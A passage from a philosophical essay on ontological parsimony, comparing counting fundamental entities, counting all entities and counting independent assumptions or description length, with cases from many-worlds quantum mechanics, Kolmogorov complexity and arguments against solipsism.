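
Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra think this retreat weakens the analogy with concepts. They accept the conceptual version of bang for the buck, so if the ontological version fails, entities and concepts differ in an important respect. Thunder thinks the conceptual version is also false. He argues that we can rewrite a theory to remove all its defined concepts without changing its probability, so having many of them cannot make it more likely to be true. If Thunder is right, Schaffer can give up both versions without damaging the analogy. But this would not help Schaffer much, because Thunder also rejects the analogy on the grounds that defined concepts can be eliminated.

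Baron and Tallant object, less successfully, that bang for the buck sometimes supports the Razor. They compare two theories. In one, a fundamental entity grounds four others, each of which grounds one more, making nine entities in all. In the other, a fundamental entity grounds two others, each of which grounds four more, making eleven. Schaffer's principle favours the theory with eleven. Baron and Tallant think this is because that theory gets more out of fewer intermediate entities, and that only the Razor is sensitive to economy at that level. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra give a simpler explanation, that the theory with eleven entities has ten derived ones and its rival has eight. In any case, the example does not favour the Razor, since the theory with nine entities is more economical by the total count.

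### Korman's argument from explanation

Korman starts from the idea that we posit things in order to explain. He writes that the most parsimonious theory "explains all that needs to be explained using the fewest resources". Since we explain everything in terms of fundamental objects, he concludes that they are the ones to count.

Thunder points out that these premises, taken literally, support a different conclusion. If fundamental objects can explain everything that needs explaining, the most parsimonious theory posits only those objects, and therefore no tables. A supporter of the Razor could accept that result, but Korman wanted to show that we can keep the tables and ignore them when we count.

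He then mentions "fundamental explanations", so Thunder restates the argument in those terms. A fundamental explanation is a fact that makes another fact hold but does not itself hold in virtue of anything further. For example, a lamp may stay up because a table supports it, but this explanation is not fundamental, because the table supports the lamp in virtue of how the table's particles behave. On the restated argument, the most parsimonious theory is the one whose fundamental explanations use the fewest resources. Since only fundamental objects appear in those explanations, only they count when measuring a theory's parsimony.

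The restated argument is valid, but Thunder thinks it begs the question. Korman defines a fundamental object as one that features in facts that hold in virtue of nothing further. By this definition, fundamental explanations can mention only fundamental objects. The premise that we should count the resources used in these explanations therefore already means that we should count only fundamental objects. Da Vee makes the same complaint.

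Korman could avoid the circle by defining fundamental objects differently, for instance as those that nothing grounds, which is Schaffer's definition. Thunder replies that the premise would still need support. Someone who counts everything will ask why the resources used in other explanations don't matter.

One possible reason is that counting both the table and its particles would be double counting. The table holds up the lamp only because the particles do, so it adds nothing to what they do. This gives Korman's premise some independent support, but we could also avoid double counting by leaving the table out of our theory. To prefer a theory that includes the table, we need some other reason to believe that it exists, and Korman's premises don't provide one.

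### The bias towards the built

Bennett thinks that scientists already follow the Laser in practice. She observes that we want to know what water consists of and how its components come to behave as water does, not just that water exists. When scientists encounter a new phenomenon, they first try to explain it with things they already believe in, and they posit a new fundamental entity or force only as a last resort. Bennett calls this a bias towards the "built", her term for derived entities. The bias would make sense if a theory improved when entities it had treated as fundamental were reclassified as derived.

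Thunder's reply depends on what "phenomenon" means. If it means new data, scientists who try to explain the data with familiar things are avoiding new posits of any sort, as the Razor recommends. If it means a new object or process, scientists may want to find out whether it has components without preferring that it does. A physicist can test whether a particle is charged without being biased towards charged particles. When scientists do expect components, past experience is enough to explain why, because large things have always turned out to consist of smaller ones.

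Bennett could answer that scientists also regard the discovery of components as progress. They do, but the discovery explains something previously unexplained, which is reason enough to welcome it. As with Esther and Feng, the example includes an explanatory gain as well as a smaller foundation.

Bennett also gives a more abstract example, in which two theories agree about what exists, but one treats everything as fundamental and the other derives some of it from the rest. "Surely", she writes, the second is "simpler in the way that matters". Thunder responds with two theories of the same 100 quarks, one that treats them all as fundamental and one that derives 99 of them from the remaining one. Both theories posit 100 entities, so the Razor favours neither, whereas the Laser strongly favours the theory with one fundamental quark. Thunder finds the theory with 100 fundamental quarks clearly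 preferable and thinks parsimony gives no reason to think otherwise. At the very least, he says, it is not obvious that the theory with one fundamental quark is better.

This is a good answer to Bennett's "surely", but the theory with one fundamental quark has other defects. It does not explain how a quark could make another quark exist. It also arbitrarily picks one quark over 99 others of the same sort. If each is equally likely to be the fundamental one, no specific version of the theory can have a probability above 0.01. The derivation of water from hydrogen and oxygen has neither defect, and priority monism avoids the arbitrary choice because there is only one universe. A supporter of the Laser can therefore say that parsimony favours the theory with one fundamental quark but that its other defects outweigh this. Baron and Tallant made the same kind of reply for the Razor in the case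 of Esther and Feng.

Bennett also argues that the fundamental entities necessitate the derived ones, and that derived entities therefore don't count against a theory's simplicity. Both arguments concern theories with the same foundation.

### Fewer unexplained entities

Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra reject all of Schaffer's arguments but offer two of their own for preferring theories with fewer fundamental entities. One is that fundamental entities are unexplained, so a theory with fewer of them leaves less unexplained, which is a merit.

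Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra think a fair test must exclude cases like Esther and Feng, in which one theory explains the other's foundation but not vice versa. Their example of two theories that disagree about whether objects ground properties or properties ground objects meets this condition. There are fewer properties than objects in the example, so the theory that makes properties fundamental leaves fewer entities unexplained, and they accept that this is a reason to prefer it. The same reasoning gives some support to the theory with one fundamental quark, which leaves one quark unexplained instead of 100. Thunder could still be right that this theory is worse overall.

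Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra deny that this merit stops derived entities from counting against a theory. They imagine a theory with only 10 fundamental entities, and a rival with 9 fundamental entities that ground 1,000 derived ones. If the theories are otherwise equally good, they think the first is clearly better, because the rival is needlessly extravagant. A supporter of the Laser would not share this judgement, so it does little to settle the dispute.

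The example does reveal a gap in the argument from explanation, because how much a hypothesis leaves unexplained depends on its principles as well as its entities. The rival has one fewer unexplained entity, but it needs bridging principles to get from 9 entities to 1,009, and it may leave those unexplained too. That would add one unexplained principle if a single principle covers all the derived entities, and a thousand if each needs its own.

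### Fewer independent risks

Their other argument is the probabilistic one, in which a theory with one fundamental entity grounding four others is more probable (0.9) than a theory with two fundamental entities grounding one each (0.81). Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra conclude that we should choose the theory with fewer fundamental entities, however many entities each theory has in total, when the fundamental entities are independent and equally well supported and the evidence confirms neither theory's grounding claims.

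They recognise that this conclusion conflicts with their judgement about the theory with 1,000 derived entities. If each fundamental entity has a probability of 0.9, the probability of all 9 is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, and the probability of all 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. On these assumptions, the extravagant theory is the one to believe.

But as in the smaller example, this result holds only if the grounding claims add little risk. The theory with 9 fundamental entities remains ahead only if the probability that all its grounding claims are true is above 0.9. A single bridging principle with a probability of 0.95 would lower the theory's probability to about 0.37, still slightly ahead. A thousand independent grounding claims, each with a probability of 0.999, would lower it to about 0.14. A smaller foundation therefore makes a theory more probable only if the bridging principles are less risky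 than the fundamental entities they replace.

This argument does not apply to Esther and Feng, because their theories share particles. Feng's theory entails that all 100 of Esther's types of particle exist, so it cannot be more probable than the claim that they exist. Feng's theory can still be more probable than Esther's, but only because she also claims that these particles are fundamental. We cannot tell how probable that further claim is just from the number of fundamental types in each theory.

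Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra think their argument supports the Laser only when the theories' foundations differ, because the calculation makes the theory with fewer independent fundamental entities more probable. If two theories have the same 10 fundamental entities and one adds 10 derived ones, their foundations are equally probable and the argument gives no reason to prefer either theory. A supporter of the Laser might conclude from this that the additional entities are harmless, but Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra hold that if these entities explain nothing, we should still prefer the theory without them, because we would have less reason to think that any evidence supports them. The argument from explanation also gives no reason to prefer either theory, since both leave the same 10 fundamental entities unexplained.

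## The case for counting independent assumptions instead of entities

If the risk that derived entities add depends on how many separate claims guarantee them, one could count those claims instead of entities, as some physicists and computer scientists recommend. On their view, a theory's simplicity depends on what one has to state to specify it, and anything that follows from those statements doesn't make the theory less simple, however much of it there is.

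The physicist Sean Carroll defends this view in a blog post, *Does This Ontological Commitment Make Me Look Fat?* An interviewer had credited the philosopher of physics Craig Callender with the opinion that a multiverse is too extravagant an explanation for why the early universe had low entropy (roughly, was so orderly). Carroll thinks people who object to a multiverse on these grounds picture a theory as a wheelbarrow that gets heavier with each universe they load into it. He would instead count "the number of separate ideas, or concepts, or equations". He denies that the set of all integers is ontologically heavier than the set of integers between zero and a googol (10¹⁰⁰), even though the first set is infinite and the second is finite.

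The integers are a good example of an infinite collection with a short description, but a weaker example of an uncontroversial one, because nominalists object to numbers. Nominalists would also object to just the first googol integers, though, so Carroll is right that the dispute is not about the size of the collection.

### Many worlds and the multiverse

Carroll's main case comes from quantum mechanics. The theory describes a physical system by a quantum state, which changes smoothly over time according to the Schrödinger equation. The state can be a superposition, which might combine a state in which a particle is on the left with one in which it is on the right. But anyone who measures the particle's position finds it in one place. Many textbooks add a second law to explain this, under which measurement makes the state collapse at random to one of the alternatives. In the 1950s Hugh Everett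 proposed dropping this law. Without it, the measuring device and the observer enter the superposition too, and each part of it develops like an ordinary world in which the measurement had one result.

The many-worlds interpretation posits far more entities than a theory with collapse, but it has fewer laws. Carroll counts only a quantum state and a Hamiltonian, the mathematical operator that determines how the state changes. *Combining Bohm and Everett* (2012) describes the trade-off less favorably, as conceptual economy that may come "at the price of ontological excess".

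Both sides have appealed to Ockham's razor. *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2017) quotes the physicist Anton Zeilinger, who asks why anyone should invent so many worlds when other interpretations do without them, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who replies that many worlds adds nothing at the fundamental level. Everett himself used simplicity against David Bohm's theory, in which a wave guides particles that always have definite positions. *Historical Debates over the Physical Reality of the Wave Function* (2026) quotes his complaint that, once the wave is real, "the associated particle is superfluous". According to *What Naturalness Measures* (2026), physicists' trust in simplicity conflates economy in entities with the beauty of laws, though the two have separate histories. Zeilinger seems to mean economy in entities, and Carroll something closer to the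 beauty of laws.

Greaves and Carroll both exempt the worlds from the count, Greaves because they are derived and Carroll because they follow from laws already stated. The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2026) argues in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* that there is not even an approximate fact about how many worlds there are. Dividing the quantum state into worlds requires a choice of scale, and a description with 100 branches at one scale can become one with 10,000 at a finer scale. A supporter of the Razor can answer that there is more than one world however they are counted, which is enough to rank the theory below a rival with a single world. But nobody can say how far below, so the supposed extravagance cannot be weighed against other considerations.

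Wallace rests his case on predictive success rather than simplicity. He argues that no known theory with collapse or hidden particles reproduces more than a fraction of the predictions of quantum mechanics, because most of those predictions depend on quantum field theory, and none of these theories extends satisfactorily to it. If he is right, the rival theories are not equally successful at prediction, and Ockham's razor, in any version, matters less to the choice between them than the popular debate suggests.

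Carroll's second case is the cosmological multiverse, a collection of regions or universes whose physical conditions may differ. He calls it a prediction rather than a theory, because physicists start with general relativity, quantum mechanics and some plausible assumptions about fields, and derive the other universes instead of assuming them. With two colleagues, he showed that even a theory with only gravity, vacuum energy and an electromagnetic field allows transitions between regions with different numbers of large spatial dimensions. He accepts as fair the objections that the multiverse is speculative and hard to test.

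*Another 100 Years of Quantum Interpretation?* (2025) discusses a proposal by the physicists Raphael Bousso and Leonard Susskind that the quantum worlds and the cosmological ones are the same, which would unify two hypotheses that each posit endless worlds. The paper also objects that many worlds explains quantum theory less deeply than deriving it from a more fundamental theory would. Even a theory with very few assumptions can leave unexplained why they hold.

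Moshe, a commenter on Carroll's post, raised a problem that remains even if one counts assumptions instead of universes. Cosmologists who use the multiverse to explain a feature of our universe need to know not only that other universes exist but also what they are like, what produced them and how to assign probabilities across them. In Moshe's view, each of these is an independent assumption. Carroll replied that this reflects the present state of the theory and should improve. Moshe doubted it, because even in toy models where everything is finite and calculable, he could not see which principle selects the probabilities.

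### Callender's reply

Replying in the comments, Callender accepted that adding instances of a familiar kind seems less objectionable than adding kinds, but he thought that numbers had sometimes mattered in science, for instance when physicists posited particles to save a conservation law. He imagined two hypotheses that predict the same phenomena, one with a multiverse and one without. He wrote that people would surely choose the one without, so the number of things must matter to some degree.

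Carroll agreed that people would choose a theory without a multiverse even if the equations were equally simple, but he disagreed about why. He thought they might reasonably worry that the multiverse was vague or untestable. If those worries did not apply, he thought the only reason left to reject it would be that we are "prejudiced against things we can't see".

Pairs of hypotheses like Callender's are hard to find, because removing the unseen things usually requires an extra law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, gives an example in *Decoherence is Simple*, on the Read the Sequences website. A spaceship travels so far that the expansion of the universe prevents any signal from it ever reaching us again. One hypothesis is that the ship carries on, and another is that it vanishes when we lose contact. Both predict the same observations for us. The second posits fewer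 particles, but it needs a law that things vanish when they pass out of our reach, which nothing else supports. Almost everyone believes that the ship carries on.

A supporter of the Razor can believe this too, since the extra law means that other things are not equal. The example shows that economy in laws can outweigh economy in entities, but it doesn't show that the number of entities is irrelevant. To test that, we would need two hypotheses with equally simple laws, as Callender stipulated, and he and Carroll disagree about such cases. Nolan's hypotheses of one particle and of seventeen million are such a pair, and most people prefer the single particle.

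### Description length

Counting ideas or equations is imprecise, because one can combine two equations into one or hide a complicated idea behind a short word. Carroll suggests Kolmogorov complexity as a stricter measure. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a programming language U and a string of symbols x,

K_U(x) = the length of the shortest program p for which U(p) = x.

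As *The Beginning and the End* (2013) explains, a string that repeats "ab" 32 times has low complexity because a short program can produce it. A string of the same length without any pattern has high complexity because no program that produces it is much shorter than one that lists it in full. The complexity of a physical theory is the length of the shortest program that simulates the world according to that theory.

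The measure becomes a rule for choosing theories if each theory T starts with a weight of

2^(−K(T)).

Every additional bit halves the weight, so a theory that is 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. If the language is designed so that no complete program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most one and can serve as probabilities. Evidence then changes them according to Bayes' theorem, and a long theory can end up with more weight than a short one by predicting the data better.

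Yudkowsky stresses that K measures the length of the program, not the memory it uses when it runs. A gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms, and physicists accepted this on a finite amount of evidence. A theory with that many separately specified laws would need far more evidence. He thinks each detail a theory has to mention explicitly counts against it, because that detail excludes alternatives that could have been true instead.

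K depends on the programming language, but only up to a point. Suppose that a program of length c translates language V into language U. Anything with a description of a given length in V then has a description at most c bits longer in U. The same holds in the other direction, so for any two general-purpose languages there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c.

The constant does not grow with x, which is why mathematicians often ignore it. Whether philosophers can ignore it is less clear.

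### A set can be simpler than its members

There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, binary strings of length 1,000. The instruction "print every binary string of length 1,000" specifies them all, and in most programming languages it takes a line or two. Some individual strings, such as the string of 1,000 zeros, also have short descriptions, but almost all need far more, about 1,000 bits. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each produces at most one string, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that short.

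The physicist Max Tegmark uses this kind of comparison to defend multiverses in *Many Worlds in Context* (2009). A theory of one universe has to specify its initial conditions and physical constants. A multiverse theory can leave out the initial conditions if every set of them occurs somewhere, and the constants if they take every possible value. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber argues similarly in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* that computing all possible universes takes less information than computing one. A short program can run every universe in turn, but a program for a single universe with random events has to list the outcome of each event.

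If we measure simplicity by counting independent assumptions, adding entities can make a theory simpler. This could not happen if we counted entities, whether all of them or only the fundamental ones.

### The cost of saying where we are

Another commenter on Carroll's post, Jeremy, pointed out that one branch of the tree is ours, and that a theory should account for this too. Carroll agreed that this extra information should be counted, but he thought it added little because it was "just one fact, not an infinite number of universes".

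However, a single fact can take many bits to state. Specifying the set of all 1,000-bit strings still leaves another 1,000 bits to identify one of them. The total is slightly more than it takes to specify that string directly, so using the set to describe a particular member saves no bits.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, would choose the theory with the shortest combined description of the initial conditions, the laws and the observer's location. His extreme example is a program that writes the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on in one endless string. Every finite string occurs somewhere in it, including a complete record of our universe, so in a sense this tiny program is a theory of everything. But specifying where our universe occurs in the output takes about as many bits as describing the universe directly, and the theory predicts nothing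 until someone specifies that location.

Locating ourselves in an ordinary large universe takes far fewer bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10²² stars have existed, so picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. He guesses that a program for the known laws of physics would take about 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and perhaps a tenth of that if compressed well. Even then, specifying our location adds less than 1 per cent to the program's length.

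A theory in which the universe contains only the solar system would save the 75 bits for the Sun. But we see other stars, so the theory would need another source for their light. *Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) describes vibrations at the boundary of a small patch of space that imitate light from distant objects. Counting entities gives some reason to favor this theory. Description length counts heavily against it, because specifying the right vibrations without simulating the stars would take far more than 75 bits.

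For many worlds, our location includes the results of past quantum measurements. After 1,000 measurements that each have two equally weighted results, it takes 1,000 bits to specify which branch we are in. A theory with random collapse also needs 1,000 bits, because its laws do not determine the results and so we must list them. Schmidhuber's comparison favours the collection of all universes only because it counts the bits needed to specify the single universe's random events but not those needed to specify our place in the collection. If we count both, the number of worlds makes no difference. The only remaining advantage of many worlds is the one Carroll began with, that it needs no law of collapse.

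In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), Tegmark recognises that specifying our location takes information, and he draws a bolder conclusion from this. He argues that if a full description of our observable universe takes 10¹⁰⁰ bits and the final theory of physics takes fewer, then we live in a multiverse and the missing bits specify which universe is ours. This follows only if the final theory is deterministic. If its laws are random, the missing bits could record the outcomes of chance events in a single universe.

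### Whether many worlds needs another assumption

The comparison above used equally weighted results, but the results of quantum measurements often have unequal weights. If a state combines two alternatives with coefficients α and β, the Born rule gives them probabilities |α|² and |β|². Suppose these are 0.9 and 0.1, and 1,000 measurements give the first result 900 times. A code based on the Born rule uses −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits for each common result and −log₂ 0.1 ≈ 3.32 bits for each rare one, about 469 bits in total. A code that treats both branches alike uses 1,000 bits. Without the Born rule, many worlds would therefore need a much longer description of our experience than a collapse theory that includes the rule.

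Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue in *Against Many Worlds* that a supporter of many worlds cannot just add the rule, even though stating it takes far fewer bits than the 531 it saves. The branches are derived, so the theory's basic laws mention nothing that the probabilities could belong to. Making the branches fundamental would solve this, but it would add the kind of mathematical structure that many worlds was meant to avoid. They see no reason to prefer such a theory to one that uses similar structure to pick out a single actual world.

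They also reject two ways of obtaining the rule without adding it as an assumption. They argue that nobody can deduce probabilities from premises that contain none, and that principles of rational choice do not help, because some branches contain people who ignore those principles and prosper. They also argue that we cannot infer the rule from its past success, since almost every conceivable pattern of results occurs in some branch. Wallace disagrees. He holds that objective probabilities just are the squared sizes of the coefficients once branches have stopped interfering, and he thinks many worlds may explain better than its rivals why these probabilities should guide our expectations.

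If Wallace is right, Carroll's short list is complete. But if Adlam and Barandes are right, the theory's brevity is no merit, because it leaves out something its predictions require. Counting assumptions cannot settle this, since the two sides disagree about what follows from the assumptions.

### Identical particles and irregular arrangements

In the many-worlds case, counting assumptions and counting fundamental entities favour the same theory. The two methods give different results when a theory has many fundamental entities of the same sort. An example is a row of 1,000 sites, each either empty or holding one fundamental particle, where all the particles are of the same type.

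| Arrangement | Fundamental tokens | Fundamental types | Bits for the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every site filled | 1,000 | 1 | Very few |
| Every second site filled | 500 | 1 | Very few |
| A typical irregular 500 sites filled | 500 | 1 | About 995 |
| A typical irregular 10 sites filled | 10 | 1 | About 78 |

The figures of 995 and 78 come from the roughly 2⁹⁹⁵ ways to choose 500 sites out of 1,000 and the roughly 2⁷⁸ ways to choose 10. The Laser favours the last arrangement when applied to tokens, because that arrangement has the fewest particles, but favours none of them when applied to types. Description length favours the first two, even though they contain 50 or 100 times as many particles as the last.

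The number of entities still has some effect on description length. Writing an arbitrary whole number n takes about log₂ n bits, so a hypothesis with seventeen million particles may be about 24 bits longer than a hypothesis with one. That agrees with Nolan's judgement, though Carroll's slogan would suggest otherwise. But the agreement is partly luck. A googol can be written briefly as 10¹⁰⁰, while a typical 40-digit number takes more than 130 bits, so a hypothesis with a googol particles can be shorter than one with far fewer. It is hard to believe that the hypothesis with a googol particles is more likely just because its number is round.

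How much an irregular arrangement adds to a theory's complexity also depends on whether the theory needs to specify it. Yudkowsky points out that the air molecules in a room at 22 °C could be in an enormous number of arrangements, nearly all of which would give the same thermometer reading. A theory that predicts the reading doesn't have to specify which one is actual. By contrast, an explanation of a billiards shot that relies on ten specific collisions works only if all ten happened, and an explanation with five is better. The 995 bits count against a theory only if its predictions depend on exactly which sites are full.

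The two measures also treat laws differently. Two theories may posit the same fundamental particles while one has a single law of motion and the other has forty. The Laser does not distinguish between them unless laws are entities, but the second theory takes longer to state. Bridging principles also add to a theory's length, even when the Laser does not count the entities they introduce.

### Economy of primitive concepts

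Carroll's list of things to add up includes concepts, which metaphysicians usually assess separately from entities. Finocchiaro (2020) argues in *A Puzzle About Parsimony* that they cannot keep the two assessments separate. Many metaphysicians want to minimise the kinds of entity and the kinds of primitive concept in a theory, but see no merit in minimising the number of primitive concepts within a kind, such as "is a part of" and "overlaps". Thunder's example defined overlap in terms of parthood, but parthood can also be defined in terms of overlap, because on standard assumptions one thing is a part of another if everything that overlaps the first also overlaps the second. It therefore seems arbitrary to insist on one of them.

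Finocchiaro points out that, by Quine's test, we can stop positing composite objects only by giving up the predicate "is a composite object". Anyone who wants fewer kinds of entity must therefore want fewer primitive predicates, at least of the sort that commit us to entities. He thinks the connection is stronger if, as many metaphysicians assume, good primitive concepts match the structure of the world. Removing a kind of entity and removing its predicate would then both reduce the structure we posit, and it would be odd to value only one.

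Finocchiaro's own example shows that this may simplify little. Someone who denies that composite objects exist still wants to say things like "some composite objects are larger than others". Finocchiaro replaces "composite object" with "arranged composite-object-wise", which applies to several particles together, and uses variables that stand for several things at once. To restate "some composite objects are in contact only with one another", he needs variables for groups of groups. The number of predicates stays the same, because one has replaced another, and the logic becomes more complicated. The puzzle applies to predicates that carry commitments, not to the length of the whole theory.

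Finocchiaro notes that the Laser weakens the connection, because removing a predicate for derived entities does not change the number of fundamental ones. But he thinks the puzzle remains for fundamental entities and their predicates. One could escape it by rejecting Quine's test, or by finding a principled reason to minimise some predicates and not others. Finocchiaro prefers to accept that the number of primitive concepts matters more than metaphysicians have assumed, although he admits he does not know how to choose between parthood and overlap.

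Description length makes that choice less troubling. A theory that takes only parthood as primitive can define overlap in a line, and one that takes only overlap can define parthood just as briefly, so the two theories differ by a few bits at most. A theory that takes both as primitive needs an axiom to connect them, which is about as long as the definition would have been. This supports the metaphysicians who thought the choice hardly mattered. It also fits Schaffer's view that defined concepts don't count against a theory, since one can delete them. Primitive concepts, however, now count only for what they add to the length. But if exactly one of the two concepts matches the structure of the world, a difference of a few bits doesn't indicate which one it is.

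### Whether description length measures our language

The obvious objection to measuring simplicity by description length is that the length depends on the describer's vocabulary. Yudkowsky quotes a joke that the simplest explanation of anything is that the woman down the street is a witch and she did it. The sentence is short only because English has a word for witches. He replies that a program would have to specify what a witch is and what she did, making it longer than a program for the laws of motion.

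This deals with English, but programming languages have vocabularies too, and a language could have a single short instruction that simulates a witch. The constant c limits how far two languages can disagree, and when theories make different predictions, enough evidence will eventually outweigh it. Evidence can't do this when theories make the same predictions. Suppose many worlds takes 300 bits in one language and a collapse theory takes 340. In another language, the figures might be 345 and 310. A constant of 45 bits allows these differences, which reverse the order of the theories. The first language makes many worlds about 10¹² times more probable than the collapse theory, and the second makes it about 3 × 10¹⁰ times less probable.

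Nobody knows the real figures. No program can compute K for every string, so in practice one can only find short descriptions and hope they are close to the shortest. Hutter thought it would take a major effort just to find out whether the standard model of particle physics plus gravity is shorter than string theory. Carroll's claim that many worlds is simpler is plausible because the theory seems to remove a law without adding anything, but nobody has measured the programs.

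A defender could restrict the comparison to languages whose primitive terms match the fundamental structure of the world. This would rule out a language with a special instruction for witches, and description length would then measure something about the world. Sider's interest in economy of primitive concepts suggests a similar approach. But the defender would have to know what is fundamental before measuring anything, and counting assumptions was attractive partly because it avoided that question.

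Another defence is that short descriptions have a good record. Yudkowsky cites researchers in statistics and artificial intelligence who have tested which definitions of simplicity help programs to predict new data. Some theorems also show that a short rule that fits past data well will probably go on working. In *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts that such results prove Ockham's razor. The theorems work because there are few short rules, so any of them is unlikely to fit by chance. The same guarantee would apply to an equally small list of very long rules if someone drew it up before seeing the data.

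The record also concerns predictions, which limits its use in metaphysics. Any two theories that predict the same things have the same shortest program for producing those predictions. This includes the theory that the spaceship carries on and the theory that it vanishes. To distinguish such theories, we have to measure the theories themselves, including everything they posit beyond what we could observe. Success in prediction cannot show that the shorter theory is more likely to be true, because both would have been equally successful.

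## Whether counting every entity favours solipsism

Solipsism is the view that nothing exists except one's own stream of experience. Hardly anybody believes it, yet it posits less than any other theory that fits the evidence. A critic of the total count can therefore argue as follows:

1. If every entity counts against a theory, then of two theories that fit the evidence, the one with fewer entities is better.
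2. Solipsism fits the evidence and posits one stream of experience. Realism about the external world fits it too, but posits some 10⁸⁰ atoms and everything they compose.
3. So if every entity counts against a theory, solipsism is better than realism.
4. Solipsism is not better than realism.
5. So it is false that every entity counts against a theory.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Even if solipsists had to count each experience separately, a thousand experiences a second over a life of 80 years (about 2.5 billion seconds) would come to only 2.5 × 10¹². Realists believe in those experiences as well as the atoms. If every combination of atoms forms a whole, the realists' total is about 2 to the power of 10⁸⁰.

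The first premise is weaker, because it ignores everything except the number of entities. Rachiele (2019), answering a question on the website AskPhilosophers, agrees that a razor of this kind favours solipsism. But it would favour even more strongly the theory that nothing exists, which is ruled out by the fact that we have experiences. Rachiele therefore adds the usual clause "other things being equal", which lets realism win despite positing more entities if it explains the evidence better. Rachiele leaves it to the reader to decide whether it does.

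Philosophers have also appealed to simplicity against solipsism. Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, includes the defence of realism among the philosophical uses of simplicity that Sober examined in 2015. According to Lange, Sober found that many such arguments fall short of the justified uses of parsimony in science. Solipsism and realism can hardly each be simpler than the other, unless their defenders mean different things by "simple".

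### Russell's hungry cat

The best-known argument that realism is simpler comes from Russell (1912), in the chapter *The Existence of Matter* of *The Problems of Philosophy*. A cat appears in one part of a room and later in another. A real cat would have walked across while nobody was looking, but a cat that is only a set of sensations would not have existed in between and would have come into existence again in a new place. A real cat also gets hungry between meals, whereas it would be odd for a cat's appetite to grow while the cat did not exist. Russell thought that other people's speech was even harder to explain without other minds, and he concluded that "every principle of simplicity" favours the natural view.

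Russell meant that belief in physical objects tends to "simplify and systematize our account of our experiences", which is closer to elegance than to parsimony because it does not involve counting entities. A supporter of the total count can accept his argument and say that the realist's extra objects are justified because they connect experiences that the solipsist has to leave unconnected. Russell did not think the argument conclusive. He admitted that solipsism leads to no logical absurdity and that dreams leave a slight doubt.

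Schwitzgebel and Moore (2015), in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*, reject solipsism but think Russell's case against it is poor. They find it odd to call a world of billions of people and far more objects simpler than a single stream of experience. They also point out that cats in dreams seem hungry, and people in dreams seem to speak, with no real hunger or other mind behind them. Russell had argued that science can more or less explain dreams if there is a physical world. But a solipsist can similarly explain apparent cats and people as imperfect projections of oneself. This explanation is sketchy, but so is the current science of dreaming.

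The solipsist can also posit laws that connect experiences directly. When I seem to move my eyes to the left, my visual field shifts to the right. When I see something round and reach for it, I feel something round. A real ball would explain the match between sight and touch, but so would a law that such experiences go together. Schwitzgebel and Moore think an open-minded inquirer should regard a whole new category of non-experiential things as a lot to posit to explain regularities like these.

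Schwitzgebel has suggested a further reply for the solipsist. If simplicity means leaving few coincidences unexplained, a small world of experience should have far fewer of them than an enormous physical universe. This reply treats every unexplained fact as a coincidence, but a coincidence is a match between things that have no reason to match. The mass of a distant star may be unexplained without involving any such match. Realism certainly contains more unexplained facts, but Russell's complaint was that solipsism leaves matches unexplained, such as the one between the cat's behaviour and the time since its last meal.

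The argument from common causes also relies on matches. In *Why not solipsism?* (1994), Sober describes its standard form. Experiences as of seeing a tiger and experiences as of hearing one tend to occur together, and a tiger would cause both. In *Reichenbach's cubical universe and the problem of the external world* (2011), Sober tries to strengthen the argument by considering interventions. A man on a beach sees and hears breaking waves. If he closes his eyes he still hears them, and if he covers his ears he still sees them, so neither experience causes the other. Schwitzgebel answers that an earlier beach experience could have caused both. The solipsist then needs only a chain of experiences, each producing the next.

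### Three experiments

Schwitzgebel ran three experiments on himself in a single day, with Moore as his apparent collaborator, to find regularities that a solipsist could not explain so easily. He relied on introspection, ordinary scientific reasoning and his memory since the experiments began, without assuming that his computer, his body or Moore existed. He was arguing against a narrow form of solipsism, which denies that even an unconscious part of the mind exists. On that view, he argued, nothing should calculate, remember or plan better than his conscious mind.

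In the first experiment, a spreadsheet seemed to generate 20 numbers between 1,000 and 4,000, leaving out multiples of 2, 3 and 5. Schwitzgebel spent about two seconds guessing whether each was prime. The spreadsheet then classified each number as prime or not, and he worked out the right answers by hand. He repeated the test with Roman numerals.

The second experiment tested Schwitzgebel's memory. Moore read out 20 three-digit numbers twice, and Schwitzgebel tried to recall them. Moore then showed him what was supposedly the same list and revealed that it came from the decimal expansion of 1/2012. A second list, of three-letter groups, used every other letter from a passage of Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. Schwitzgebel checked that both lists followed these rules. Since the rules also yielded the items he had remembered, he inferred that the forgotten items had been on the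 original lists too. Schwitzgebel and Moore put the probability of so many matches occurring by chance at about one in a million, even allowing for a billion possible rules.

In the third experiment, Schwitzgebel played 20 games of speed chess against Moore, with about five seconds per move. He lost 17, and one ended in stalemate.

| Test | Schwitzgebel | Apparent outside source | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
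| Primes, ordinary numerals | 11 of 20 right | 19 of 20 right | 0.008 |
| Primes, Roman numerals | 13 of 20 right | 19 of 20 right | 0.044 |
| Recall of numbers | 7 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Below 0.001 |
| Recall of letter groups | 8 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Below 0.001 |
| Chess games with a winner | 2 of 19 won | 17 of 19 won | Below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this uneven if there were no real difference. Schwitzgebel later found that the spreadsheet's two apparent mistakes were his own errors, one in long division and one in converting a Roman numeral.

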